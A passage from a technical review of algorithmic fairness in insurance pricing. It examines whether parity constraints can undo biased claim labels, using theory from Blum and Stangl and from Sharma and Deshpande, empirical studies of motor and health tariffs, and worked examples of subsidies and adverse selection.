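| Fraud flag | Wrong record | More fraudulent | Investigations of random claims |
| Fault for an accident | Wrong record | Riskier | Photographs, dashcam footage, witnesses |
| Claim payment | Wrong record of what the insurer owed | Cheaper | New assessments of random losses |
| Medical spending as a measure of need | Wrong target | Healthier | Diagnoses and test results |
| Death | Correct record of unjust conditions | Riskier for life insurance | Social and medical history |
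| Damage to a house | Correct record of unjust conditions | Riskier | History of the area |

An insurer has the best chance of detecting a wrong target. If it holds medical records as well as bills, it can repeat Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison. The comparison will still miss illness among people who never saw a doctor, so it may underestimate the difference in need.

An insurer could check past claim payments for bias by having a random sample of old losses reassessed. It may already have useful evidence, since about two thirds of the Oklahoma claims included an engineer's report. It could also compare what it paid for neighbouring homes after the same storm. To look for racial differences, it would need to know policyholders' race or, as in the Oklahoma and Texas studies, rely on the racial make-up of their neighbourhoods.

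Fraud flags sometimes allow a further check without new investigations. Favier and colleagues model label bias by assuming that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. Under this assumption, if investigators wrongly flag 10% of group B's honest claims, they do so at the same rate for every kind of claim. Each kind of claim from B should then have a flag rate of at least 10%, unless investigators miss more than 90% of frauds.

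Suppose only 2% of B's windscreen claims are flagged. Then no more than 2% of B's honest claims can be wrongly flagged. If 15.4% of another kind of claim from B are flagged, at least 13.7% of all claims of that kind must be fraudulent. This rules out the earlier possibility that only 6% were fraudulent and the other flags were false accusations. But the check fails if investigators trust B's windscreen claims and distrust its larger ones, because the chance of a wrong label then depends on the kind of claim.

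Fault in an accident can be hard to check because the police report may be the insurer's main evidence of who caused it. Records of deaths or damaged houses can be correct even when unjust conditions contributed to the losses, and rechecking them will then confirm the labels. An insurer can find out whether housing explains a difference in mortality, or whether flood exposure explains a difference in claims, but it needs evidence from outside its own files to learn why one group lives in worse housing or on a floodplain.

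## Whether parity recovers the truth from biased labels

An insurer that cannot recheck its labels might impose parity in the hope that the model will make the decisions it would have made with correct labels. In theory, this works in one case, where the groups' true outcome rates are equal and the errors fall at random on one group's favourable labels. If the true rates differ, the errors follow a pattern or records are missing, parity can fail to recover those decisions and sometimes makes the model's decisions worse. Nearly all of this research concerns yes/no decisions, and only part of it applies to premiums.

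### Accuracy on the wrong labels

Suppose 1,000 people from each of groups A and B apply for cover, and half the applications in each group look strong and half look weak. In both groups, 60% of the strong applicants and 40% of the weak ones are truly good risks. An insurer that knew these rates and had to accept or reject each applicant would accept the strong ones in both groups. But its underwriters have recorded a random quarter of B's good risks as bad, so only 45% of B's strong applicants and 30% of its weak ones are good risks according to the records.

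A model that fits these records accepts the strong applicants in group A and refuses everyone in group B. Imposing parity makes it accept the strong applicants in both groups.

| Rule | Agreement with recorded labels | Agreement with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 61.25% | 55% |
| Parity | 58.75% | 60% |

Parity lowers accuracy by 2.5 points when measured against the records, but raises it by 5 points when measured against the truth. The same records could be correct, however, if B's strong applicants really are good risks only 45% of the time, in which case the 2.5-point loss is real. The middle column is identical in both cases, so no accuracy test on the records can distinguish them, however many records there are. For this reason, Favier and colleagues call the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy false, at least where the data are biased.

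An insurer that can put a limit on the share of wrong labels can work out which accuracy gaps between two rules might reverse if the labels were corrected. Correcting one label can make one rule's prediction wrong and the other's right, so the gap can change by at most twice the share of wrong labels. If no more than 1% of labels are wrong, a gap of over 2 percentage points cannot reverse. In the example, 6.25% are wrong, so even a 12-point gap could reverse.

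### Equal opportunity under random errors

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) provides the standard theory. Its model has an advantaged group A, whose data are correct, and a disadvantaged group B, which makes up a share r of the population. The best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group. It is wrong for the same share d of each group, because the available characteristics do not fully determine the outcome. This error is ordinary noise rather than bias, and d is 0.4 in the example above. These assumptions give the two groups equal base rates.

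Bias then enters group B's data in two ways. Some records go missing, at rates that depend on whether the true label is favourable. Of the favourable labels that remain, a random share v are changed to unfavourable. The learner has only the biased data. Among the classifiers that satisfy a fairness constraint on those data, it picks the one with the fewest errors against the recorded labels. Blum and Stangl ask when that classifier is also the best one for the true data. They assume unlimited records, so there is no sampling error.

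They find that equal opportunity recovers the best classifier under a wide range of conditions. If B makes up at most a quarter of the population and d is below one third, it does so whatever share of B's favourable labels is wrong and whatever share of its records is missing, as long as neither share is 100%.

The correct rule still passes the label-based test despite errors in the labels, because random flips leave a random sample of B's good risks recorded as good. In the example, strong applicants make up 60% of B's true good risks (300 of 500) and 60% of its recorded ones (225 of 375), the same as in A.

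Equalised odds excludes the correct rule. It also requires equal acceptance rates among people with unfavourable labels, and in B these people now include some good risks. The correct rule therefore accepts 40% of A's recorded bad risks but 44% of B's.

Reweighting B's records until its favourable share matches A's works when the data have only flipped labels or only missing records, but it can fail when they have both. Blum and Stangl give an example in which a quarter of each group is truly favourable. If B has 1,200 people, 300 are truly favourable and 900 are not. Two thirds of the unfavourable records disappear, leaving 300, and half the favourable records are relabelled unfavourable. The data now have 150 favourable labels out of 600, which is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing and half the people who deserve a favourable label still lack one.

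### The exact condition for parity

Blum and Stangl judge demographic parity inadequate under every kind of bias they consider. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, reach a different conclusion. Let b₊ and b₋ be the shares of B's favourable and unfavourable records that remain in the data. According to their Theorem 7, parity recovers the best classifier if and only if

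b₊(1−d)(1 − 2d − 2r(v−d)) + b₋d(1 − 2d − 2r(1−d)) > 0 and

b₊d(1 − 2r(1−v) − 2d(1−r)) + b₋(1−d)(1 − 2d(1−r)) > 0.

If no records are missing, b₊ and b₋ are both 1. The second expression then reduces to 1 − 2d + 2rdv, which is always positive because d is below one half. The first reduces to 1 − 2d − 2r(1−d)v, so parity recovers the truth exactly when

v < (1 − 2d) / (2r(1 − d)).

With equal groups and d = 0.4, the limit is 0.2/0.6, or one third. The underwriters in the example flipped a quarter of B's favourable labels, which is within the limit.

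The limit follows from the error counts. Under parity, the model's two serious options are to accept the strong applicants in both groups or to refuse everybody. Accepting the strong applicants disagrees with 400 records in A and 425 in B, a total of 825. Refusing everybody disagrees with 500 in A and 375 in B, a total of 875, so the model chooses the correct rule, which is to accept the strong applicants. Refusing B's strong applicants would remove 50 recorded errors, but parity would force the model to refuse A's as well, which would add 100. If the underwriters had flipped 40% of B's favourable labels, the totals would be 840 and 800, and the model would refuse everybody.

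Without a constraint, the model treats B correctly only while more than half of B's strong applicants have favourable labels. This limits the tolerable share of wrong labels to (1−2d)/(2(1−d)), the parity formula with r set to 1. Parity multiplies this limit by 1/r, so it helps most when the mislabelled group is small.

| Ordinary noise d | Limit on v, no constraint | Limit with parity, B is half | Limit with parity, B is a fifth |
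|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 44% | 89% | none |
| 0.25 | 33% | 67% | none |
| 0.40 | 17% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.45 | 9% | 18% | 45% |

Equal opportunity has the same limit here. The condition that Blum and Stangl give for it, which Sharma and Deshpande prove is also necessary, begins with

(1−r)(1−2d) + r((1−d)b₊(1−2v) − d·b₋) > 0.

With b₊ = b₋ = 1 this too becomes 1 − 2d − 2r(1−d)v > 0, and the accompanying second inequality always holds.

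Blum and Stangl base their case against parity on an example with missing records. Half of each group has a favourable true label, and the characteristics predict that label perfectly, but half of group B's favourable records are missing from the data. The correct classifier then accepts one third of the people left in B's data and half of those in A's, so parity rules it out, and their criticism is right in this case. For flipped labels, they say only that parity has similar limitations. But flipping a label removes nobody from the data, so the correct classifier still accepts half of each group and satisfies parity, which makes their criticism too harsh for flipped labels.

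Theorem 7 has the opposite weakness. Blum and Stangl's example satisfies both of its inequalities, with values of 0.5 and 1, even though parity excludes the correct classifier. The proof assumes that the bias leaves the mix of people in group B unchanged. This is true when labels are flipped but not when records are removed based on their label, so the theorem is reliable only when mislabelling is the sole bias.

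Sharma and Deshpande also study recurring bias, which could arise if an insurer trains each model on decisions shaped by the last one. If each round flips 10% of B's remaining favourable labels, the formula above gives a total of 27% flipped after three rounds and 34% after four. In the example with equal groups, parity would work for three rounds and then fail.

### Borderline applicants and patterned errors

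Recovery is exact in this model because every applicant is either clearly strong or clearly weak, whereas real scores have no gap between the two. Suppose that applicants' true chances of being a good risk are spread evenly from 0 to 100% in both groups, that the groups are equal in size, and that a quarter of B's good risks are again recorded as bad. The correct cut-off is 50%. An unconstrained model uses that cut-off for A but 67% for B, so it wrongly refuses 17% of B's applicants. With parity, the cut-off is 57% in both groups, and the model wrongly refuses 7% of each. This is an improvement overall, but some of A's applicants are now wrongly refused too. If B made up only a fifth of applicants, the common cut-off would be 52.6%.

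*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) proves that this pattern holds generally for continuous scores. When a decision-maker underrates qualified people in the disadvantaged group, parity and equal opportunity both raise the cut-offs for both groups. Both rules still satisfy their own criterion on correct data, but the decision-maker makes worse choices than it would with correct labels. If few people in the disadvantaged group are qualified, a small bias moves the group's cut-off further under parity than under equal opportunity.

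The kind of error in the biased data determines which fairness criteria a rule learned from that data still meets on correct data.

| Error in the training data | Parity | Equal opportunity | Equal acceptance of the unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the disadvantaged group labelled unqualified | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Unqualified people in the advantaged group labelled qualified | Survives | Usually fails | Survives |
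| Characteristics of the disadvantaged group mismeasured | Usually fails | Usually fails | Usually fails |

Parity is the only one of the three that still works under both kinds of label error. This is the best general argument for it when an insurer knows the labels are wrong but not in which direction. The last row covers biased inputs, such as traffic tickets that overstate how badly one group drives.

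Liao and Naghizadeh tested the first row on American credit scores. They treated the recorded repayment rates as true, then lowered those of Black borrowers. Even at fairly low levels of bias, the unconstrained lender refused every Black applicant. All the fairness constraints they tried prevented this. However, the constraint meant to close the gap between the groups in the acceptance of unqualified people left a gap of about 0.04 on the biased data, when it could be below 0.01 with correct data.

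Sharma and Deshpande avoid the problem of borderline cases by letting the model decline to classify people whose chances lie between d and 1−d. Equal opportunity then recovers the best decisions for everyone else, under the same conditions as before and provided those decisions themselves satisfy equal opportunity. An insurer could send the unclassified cases to an underwriter, though perhaps it should avoid those who mislabelled the records.

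Errors that follow a pattern are harder to deal with. These recovery results assume that, within a group, every good risk is equally likely to be recorded as bad. Suppose A has 4,000 applicants and B has 1,000, half of B live in one city, and underwriters recorded half of B's good risks there as bad but made no mistakes elsewhere. The share of wrong labels is again a quarter, far below the limit of 83%. But the records show 30% good risks among B's strong applicants in the city, and 40% among its weak applicants elsewhere.

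An unconstrained model accepts B's strong applicants outside the city and wrongly refuses the 250 strong applicants inside the city. Parity requires the model to accept half of B, so it also accepts the 250 weak applicants outside the city. It still refuses the strong applicants in the city, and the number of wrong decisions in B doubles to 500.

### If the groups truly differ

Blum and Stangl concede that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to alleged crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups even though the offences are about equally common in each. An insurer would need comparable outside evidence about fraud or accidents to justify the same assumption.

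Now suppose the base rates differ, with 500 good risks among 1,000 applicants in A and 300 among 1,000 in B. For simplicity, assume the application perfectly reveals which applicants are good risks. Underwriters again record a random subset of B's good risks as bad.

| Share of B's good risks recorded as bad | Wrong decisions, no constraint | Wrong decisions, parity | Wrong decisions, equal opportunity |
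|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 60% | 300 | 200 | 0 |

In the first row, the labels are badly biased, but the unconstrained model still gets every decision right because two thirds of B's good risks have favourable labels. Parity causes 200 errors, either by refusing good risks in A or by accepting bad ones in B. In the second row, the unconstrained model refuses everyone in B, and parity does less harm than the bias it offsets.

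So parity can be worth imposing even when its premise is false, but only if the bias is strong enough to change decisions. Equal opportunity does better in both rows because the correct rule accepts every good risk in each group. It loses this advantage when applications are less informative. If d = 0.4, and 50% of A and 30% of B submit strong applications, the best rule accepts 60% of A's good risks and 39% of B's, so equal opportunity would rule it out, as parity does.

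### A test for an equal world

The recorded data can sometimes rule out the premise that both groups have the same base rate. Favier and colleagues assume, as in the earlier windscreen claims example, that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. They then ask whether the same true rate q in both groups could have produced the recorded data.

Each group's records put limits on q. If 80% of some kind of person in a group have a favourable label, then truly favourable people in that group must keep their label at least 80% of the time. The group's overall recorded rate must therefore be at least 0.8q. Applying the same argument to unfavourable labels gives a lower limit. In full, q must lie between

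1 − (unfavourable rate) / (highest unfavourable rate for any kind of person)

and

(favourable rate) / (highest favourable rate for any kind of person).

If the two groups' ranges do not overlap, the data cannot come from an equal world through this kind of label bias.

Favier and colleagues illustrate the test with two toy datasets in which the only characteristic is a person's degree. These are the shares of favourable labels:

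| | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate | Overall | Possible values of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, men | 0% | 75% | 100% | 71% | 71% |
| Dataset 1, women | 0% | 50% | 67% | 27% | 27% to 41% |
| Dataset 2, men | 33% | 67% | 67% | 56% | 33% to 83% |
| Dataset 2, women | 33% | 33% | 67% | 44% | 17% to 67% |

The first dataset fails because the men's true rate must be 71% and the women's cannot exceed 41%. The men's rate is fixed because no man with a bachelor's degree has a favourable label and every man with a doctorate has one, which leaves no room for errors in the men's labels. The second dataset passes because men and women could have the same true rate, anywhere from 33% to 67%.

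Failing the test does not show that the labels are unbiased. In the first dataset, women's favourable rate is two thirds of men's at every degree. That could happen if people with the same degree had equal chances but a third of women's favourable labels had been flipped. Correcting that bias would raise the women's overall rate from 27% to 41%. Parity would raise it further, to the men's rate.

The test can also show what must be true if two groups have equal fraud rates. Suppose an insurer flags 6% of A's claims as fraud and 10% of B's. In both groups it never flags one kind of claim, and it flags the most suspicious kind 30% of the time in A and 40% in B. The true fraud rate could then be 6% to 20% in A and 10% to 25% in B, so the groups could share a rate between 10% and 20%. If they do, investigators made no false accusations and missed at least 40% of A's frauds. These results would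 not support an insurer that wanted parity because it believed investigators had wrongly accused people in B.

Favier and colleagues admit that their conditions need relaxing before practical use. The test requires the true frequency of labels for every kind of person, and if a rare kind has only a handful of records, chance variation in those records could decide the result.

### Why missing records mislead parity

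Favier and colleagues prove that, when records go missing according to their labels, even the true model can violate parity on the data that remain. Suppose half of each group has an 80% chance of a favourable outcome and the other half has a 20% chance, so both groups average 50%. Half of B's favourable records then disappear, and most of these belong to people with an 80% chance. Of every 1,000 people in B, the remaining records cover 300 with an 80% chance and 450 with a 20% chance. The true model still gives each person the right chance, but its average over the remaining records is 44% for B and 50% for A.

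Imposing parity on these data forces the model to close a 6-point gap caused only by which people are missing from the data. The model will then overestimate B's chances when it is applied to the whole population.

An insurer can measure demographic parity without labels. If it has the characteristics of everyone concerned, it can avoid selection bias and should measure the gap between groups over all claims, not just those it investigated. It cannot do this for people whom redlining kept out of its records.

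Simulations by Wick and colleagues (2019), which Favier and colleagues reanalyse, fit this account. Wick and colleagues generated data in which the groups were equal, added growing amounts of label or selection bias, and tested models on the biased and the fair data. On the fair data, fairer models were also more accurate. Penalising the parity gap worked under label bias but overcorrected under selection bias, unless the researchers measured the gap on a separate, unbiased, unlabelled sample.

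The ordinary model's performance on the biased data first fell and then rose as label bias increased. When the bias is extreme, group membership alone predicts the recorded label, so a high score on the biased data can result from the bias itself.

Favier and colleagues ran ten repetitions of a similar experiment. An adversarial method, which penalises a model when another model can predict the protected attribute, performed best overall under label bias but poorly under selection bias. Reweighing performed poorly under both, which was surprising because its formula exactly reverses a particular kind of selection bias. The researchers can only guess that reweighing works badly with random forests.

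### Tests with a second set of labels

Real data with both biased and better labels are rare. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used the 856 student records on which Adriaensen and colleagues tested ProbLog4Fairness. They trained models on people's guesses about who would succeed at school, then tested the models against both the guesses and the actual results. Their benchmark covers ten fairness methods, with scores averaged over five random splits of the data.

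Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the actual results. Methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses tended to do worse on the actual results. The test is the best direct evidence that a fairness constraint can undo label bias outside a simulation, but it comes from one small dataset about schools. Defrance and colleagues also expect that some bias remains in the actual results.

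In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured the harm done by uncorrected label errors. They changed a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels in the training data to unfavourable, left the test data unchanged, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the gap between the groups in the share of truly favourable cases that the model recognised. The second column shows how well a person's group can be predicted from their other characteristics, from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect).

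| Data and disadvantaged group | Group revealed by other data | No flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Census income, women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| German credit, aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, African American | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| US employment, non-white | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

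Flipping a fifth of the labels more than doubled the gap on census income but barely changed it on employment, largely because the two datasets differ in their proxies for group membership. A model can learn to underrate a group only if its inputs reveal who belongs to it, and flipped labels did less harm when Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing characteristics. An insurer with detailed data on where people live and how they drive is probably closer to the census income case than to the employment one.

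More data on the disadvantaged group did not reliably help. With 20% of the group's favourable labels flipped, leaving it out of training gave a smaller average gap in six of eight comparisons, though several of the differences were tiny. Ceccon and colleagues imposed no fairness constraint in these experiments, so the results measure the harm from biased labels, not how well parity repairs it.

### From decisions to premiums

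Favier and colleagues warn that many of their results require a label with only two values. An insurer could apply their equal-world test to whether a driver claimed during the year, but not to how much the claims cost.

Part of the theory does carry over. Wrong labels do not change the policyholders or their characteristics, so if fair costs have the same distribution in both groups, a correct price list satisfies parity on the biased data too. However, incorrect price lists can also satisfy parity, and prices are more sensitive to estimation errors than yes/no decisions are. A decision is right as long as the estimate falls on the correct side of a cut-off, whereas every error in an estimated cost becomes an error in the premium.

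Suppose half the drivers in each group have a fair cost of 300 euros and half 500. False blame adds 25% to B's recorded costs, raising them to 375 and 625. The groups are equal in size, so the barycentre, which averages the two groups' premiums at each percentile, gives premiums of 337.50 and 562.50 euros in both. If the insurer reserves its standard tariff for drivers who cost less than 350 euros, the unconstrained model wrongly excludes B's safer drivers and parity correctly includes them. However, every premium under parity is still 12.5% above the driver's fair cost.

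Putting all the barycentre's weight on group A would give exactly 300 and 500 euros. The insurer would then face the shortfall described earlier, and would have to know that A's records are the correct ones. Blum and Stangl's model assumes this, but a real insurer would have to establish it by reassessing claims from both groups.

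## What parity costs in accuracy and who pays

Most insurers can test a model only against recorded claims. Measured against those claims, parity usually makes premiums less accurate, because it moves them away from the costs the model estimated. The published losses in accuracy look small, but there can still be large transfers between policyholders. An insurer that adopts parity when its competitors don't may also lose the customers who pay for those transfers.

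### Results on insurance data

Four studies discussed earlier applied fairness methods to motor insurance with sex as the protected attribute. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) did the same for health insurance. Where a study compared several corrections, the table shows the one that came closest to its fairness target in the main comparison. RMSE (root mean squared error) is the square root of the average squared gap between premiums and claims. Deviance is a comparable measure for claim counts, and lower values are better for both.

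| Study | Data and model | Prediction error, before → after | Link between premium and sex, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues | 234,178 Belgian liability policies, claim frequency, random forest | Deviance 0.35496 → 0.35534 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic 7.09 → 1.06 |
| *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* | Glass-breakage cover, linear model | RMSE 164.21 → 170.61 | HGR correlation 0.290 → 0.183 |
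| Boonen and colleagues | 100,000 liability policies, material damage, XGBoost | RMSE 462.37 → 465.78 | Women's average premium divided by men's 0.89 → 0.95 |
| Zhang and colleagues | US health insurance, neural network | Mean squared error 10.41 → 17.03 | Minimum premium ratio within a risk class 0.01 → 0.99 |
| Charpentier and colleagues | 12,437 French motor policyholders, three models | Not reported | Equal distributions by design |

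These results cannot be ranked because the last column contains different quantities. The ratio of averages measures only mean parity, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the HGR correlation respond to any difference between the distributions. The starting models also differ, because those in the first three rows leave out sex, while Zhang and colleagues start from one that can use it almost freely.

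Their target is α-fairness, which also differs from parity. A tariff is α-fair if, among people with the same permitted characteristics, the lowest premium is at least α times the highest. With α = 1, men and women with the same permitted characteristics pay the same, but the average premiums for men and women can still differ. In the earlier example where cost depends only on group, postcode prices of 480 and 420 euros satisfy α = 1 but leave a gap of 36 euros between the groups' average premiums.

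Only Simon and colleagues' forest passed the parity test used in its study. In the glass-breakage study, the most effective correction removed the variables for second driver, gearbox, fuel and car price, which reduced the HGR correlation by 37% and raised the RMSE by 3.9%. The researchers could have removed more variables, but the fairest versions lost more than 5% in accuracy.

Another of their methods, which removes linear correlations with sex, appeared to improve both accuracy and fairness, lowering RMSE to 163.03 and HGR correlation to 0.277. But this was the best result from 100 strengths of the correction, and the researchers found no pattern across them, so chance may explain much of the improvement. The fairness gain is also given as 11% in the text but works out to 4.5% from the summary table.

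Removing sex from the model had very different effects in the two datasets. In the glass-breakage data, men's average premium was 35% above women's with sex in the model and 27% above without it. In Boonen and colleagues' data, removing sex raised the ratio of women's average premium to men's from 0.74 to 0.89, which was most of the movement towards parity that any method achieved. It also accounted for about half of the total rise in RMSE, from 459.10 to 462.37.

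The barycentre method should equalise the two distributions, but in Boonen and colleagues' results it left a ratio of 0.89. They attribute this to the model's internal use of proxies, which the method does not change. That use should not matter, because the method works on finished predictions. The cause may instead lie in how they applied it or in differences between the training and test data.

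### Small errors and large transfers

A small rise in prediction error can hide a large change in premiums, because most of the error comes from chance. In the 400/500 example, suppose every claim costs exactly 5,000 euros and claims arrive independently. Even with the correct premiums, the RMSE is 1,500 euros, since most drivers claim nothing and a few claim 5,000. Charging everyone 450 euros misprices every driver by 50 euros but raises the RMSE by only 83 cents, or 0.06%.

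A better measure is how much of the model's improvement over a uniform premium is lost under parity. In the Belgian data, charging everyone the same premium gives a deviance of 0.35729. The unconstrained forest uses 14 characteristics and improves on that by only 0.65%. The parity forest's deviance is about 0.1% higher than the unconstrained forest's, so it loses 16% of that improvement. Simon and colleagues call this a 16.09% increase in deviance, which makes the loss of accuracy sound far greater than it was.

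The barycentre lost only 2% of the improvement, although it failed the parity test. It had the advantage of starting from a model that uses sex. Measured against that model, the barycentre lost about 7% of the improvement and the parity forest lost about 21%.

### The price of partial parity

If the original premiums were correct, closing half the gap between groups adds a quarter as much average squared error as closing all of it. In the partial barycentre described earlier, each premium moves t times as far as under full parity, so the average squared change is t² times as large. In the example with equal groups, closing half the gap moves each premium by 25 euros instead of 50, and the average squared change is 625 instead of 2,500.

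Simon and colleagues' results do not follow such a smooth curve. The table shows how much accuracy the forest lost at each margin for gender balance. A forest passes the parity test if its statistic is at most 1.358.

| Margin | Share of the forest's improvement lost | Parity statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 1.739 |
| 2% | 32.5% | 2.330 |
| 3% | 25.6% | 2.561 |
| 4% | 18.6% | 1.100 |
| 5% | 16.1% | 1.063 |
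| 6% | 13.0% | 1.675 |
| No constraint | 0% | 7.092 |

An insurer would have no reason to choose a margin below 5% on these data, because the forests with tighter margins were less accurate and further from parity.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, parity adds almost no error at low values of α, but the error climbs steeply at higher ones. The mean squared error is 1,660 at α = 0.2, 1,697 at 0.4, 3,350 at 0.6 and 12,798 at 0.99. About 1,600 of each figure is random noise that the researchers built in. In the formula used to simulate claims, the largest difference between men and women is among non-smokers aged 20, where men cost 180 and women 500, a ratio of 0.36. The error starts out flat because any α below 0.36 allows every group to pay its expected cost.

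On the health insurance data, the error hardly changed until α reached 0.8, then rose by 59% as α increased to 0.99. Zhang and colleagues advise insurers to plot error against α for their own data before choosing a value, which seems sensible given how different the two curves are.

### Who pays

In all four motor studies, women had lower recorded costs than men, so parity tends to make women subsidise men. The French barycentre lowers a man's predicted 10% chance of a claim to 9.83%, 9.66% or 8.92%, depending on the model, and raises a woman's prediction.

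The parity forest distributed the cost less evenly than the barycentre, which generally raised women's premiums and lowered men's. Most of the forest's premiums stayed close to the unconstrained ones. The policyholders who paid noticeably more were mostly women and those who paid less were mostly men, but some women paid less and some men paid more.

Boonen and colleagues compared each corrected premium with the prediction of a model that used sex. In the larger dataset, young women paid more than their estimated cost and young men paid less. The researchers attribute this partly to the many elderly women in the portfolio, who raise the average for women. Young women then help pay for both older women and young men. In a second dataset of 17,001 policies, younger people instead subsidised older people of the same sex under most methods.

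These subsidies go to young men, who were the more expensive group in the larger dataset. Someone who supports parity as a way to help a disadvantaged group might not welcome that result.

### Covering the claims

Under parity, total premiums must still cover the claims, which is the balance property described earlier. The glass-breakage study checked balance with the loss ratio, claims divided by premiums. On 14,000 test records, claims were 359,584 euros and predicted premiums were 360,884 euros, a ratio of 99.64%.

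One of that study's corrections moves each person's premium towards those of similar people of the opposite sex. It added 873 euros to total premiums, about 6 cents per record. It reduced the remaining difference between neighbours by 76%, but the HGR correlation did not fall. When the researchers repeated the correction until premiums stopped changing, everyone paid the same premium, which satisfies both parity and balance but uses none of the information about risk.

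Balance limits the total but not how far individual premiums can depart from cost. Zhang and colleagues impose a stricter condition, that premiums from people with the same permitted characteristics must cover those people's expected claims. This rules out subsidies from one risk class to another, which parity often requires. If cost depends only on postcode, at 533 euros in postcode 1 and 367 in postcode 2, an insurer that charges everyone the same premium must charge at least 533 euros, and would collect an average of at least 83 euros per driver more than it needs.

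Balance also depends on which population the insurer uses to calculate it. Hansen and colleagues allow a regulator to assess transfers on a reference population that differs from the insurer's own customers. Suppose the reference population is split equally between groups A and B. A surcharge of 50 euros per person on A and a rebate of 50 euros per person on B then cancel out. But if B makes up three quarters of the insurer's customers, the average cost across all customers is 475 euros and the average premium is 450, so the insurer loses 25 euros per customer.

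### Classes and transfers

A premium can differ from a person's expected cost because the insurer pools that person with others, or because it adds a surcharge or rebate to the whole class. Hansen and colleagues call these the pooling effect and the transfer effect. They measure both together as "risk inadequacy", the average squared difference between each person's premium and benchmark risk price, which in the simplest case is the expected cost.

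The two effects interact in the earlier postcode example, where cost depends only on group and postcode 1 contains 80% of B's drivers and 20% of A's. Pooling by postcode gives premiums of 480 and 420 euros. The insurer can then add an amount to every premium in postcode 1 and subtract the same amount in postcode 2.

| Transfer in postcode 1 | Premiums, postcodes 1 and 2 | Average premium, A and B | Risk inadequacy |
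|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480, 420 | 432, 468 | 1,600 |
| −30 | 450, 450 | 450, 450 | 2,500 |
| +53 | 533, 367 | 400, 500 | 4,444 |

The second row achieves parity. In the third, each group's average premium equals its average cost, but individual premiums are the least accurate. A driver from group A in postcode 1 costs 400 euros and pays 533. Hansen and colleagues point out that gains and losses within a group can cancel in this way, so correct group averages do not prove that individuals pay fair prices.

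The result also depends on how the groups are spread across the classes. If postcode 1 contained 60% of B's drivers and 40% of A's, the insurer would have to charge 700 euros there and 200 in postcode 2 to match each group's average premium to its cost. When classes are less segregated, a driver's class is weaker evidence of their group, but transfers made through class prices are also less well targeted.

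More generally, Hansen and colleagues prove that perfect pricing limits how similar the classes can be. In this example, charging every driver exactly 400 or 500 euros requires one class containing only A's drivers and another containing only B's. Any mixing misprices at least one driver. Their framework assigns people to classes by their true risk type, which an insurer cannot fully observe, so it is a theoretical benchmark that an insurer could not adopt directly as a tariff.

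### One insurer acting alone

The calculations so far assume that customers stay. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 drivers from group A, who cost 400 euros each on average, and 1,000 from group B, who cost 500, and charges them all 450. It collects 900,000 euros and expects to pay the same in claims. A rival that doesn't apply parity offers A's drivers a premium of 420 euros, and 400 of them accept.

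The insurer now has 600 drivers from A and 1,000 from B. They cost 740,000 euros but pay 720,000, so it loses 20,000. To break even, it must raise the premium to 462.50 euros. A's remaining drivers then pay 62.50 above their cost and can save 42.50 by switching, so more of them have a reason to leave. B's drivers have already lost a quarter of their subsidy. If everyone from A eventually leaves, B's drivers will pay 500 euros, as they would have without parity.

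This process, in which pricing leaves an insurer with a costlier mix of customers, is a form of adverse selection. It may stop early if people dislike switching or don't compare prices. Boonen and colleagues looked for signs of it by grouping policyholders by how much cheaper their corrected premium was than one from a model that ignores sex, then comparing the groups' actual claims. The corrected linear models tended to offer lower prices to low-risk customers, which would help the insurer, while the corrected XGBoost models tended to attract high-risk ones.

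This evidence is indirect because the data doesn't show anyone changing insurer. The benchmark also left out sex, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a rival were free to use sex in its model. Some charts apply different fairness corrections to the two types of model, so model type may not explain the whole difference.

### Rules for the whole market

A rule that binds every insurer would stop a rival from openly offering A's drivers a lower price, but the market might still divide. Suppose the rival sells only in postcode 2, at 420 euros to everyone, and all the drivers there switch. It gains 800 drivers from A and 200 from B and breaks even. The first insurer keeps 200 from A and 800 from B, and has to charge 480 euros.

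Each company now charges all its customers the same price, so each satisfies parity. But across the market, A's drivers pay 432 euros on average and B's pay 468, the same averages that proxy pricing would have produced. A regulator who checked each company separately would find no parity violation.

A common price of 450 euros for all companies would close this gap, but the company in postcode 2 would earn 30 euros per driver and the other would lose 30. Insurers would then compete for customers in postcode 2 through advertising or better service. A risk equalisation scheme can remove this incentive by moving 30 euros per driver from the company in postcode 2 to the other. Boonen and colleagues make a similar point about Irish health insurance, where a weak equalisation scheme could undermine fairness across the market.

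Simon and colleagues warn that customers could also move between insurers if every insurer used their forest but trained it on different characteristics. They suggest combining a parity method with a short list of approved rating factors. Price competition would then have less effect on which customers each insurer attracts, although insurers could still choose where to advertise.

Estimates of parity's effect on welfare rely on market models. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) reports that a regulator trained by reinforcement learning raised social welfare by about 11% over free competition in a simulated health insurance market. The regulator did not impose parity. The simulation assumed that low-risk customers respond less to price than high-risk customers do, so it is a poor guide to a market in which overcharged low-risk customers leave.

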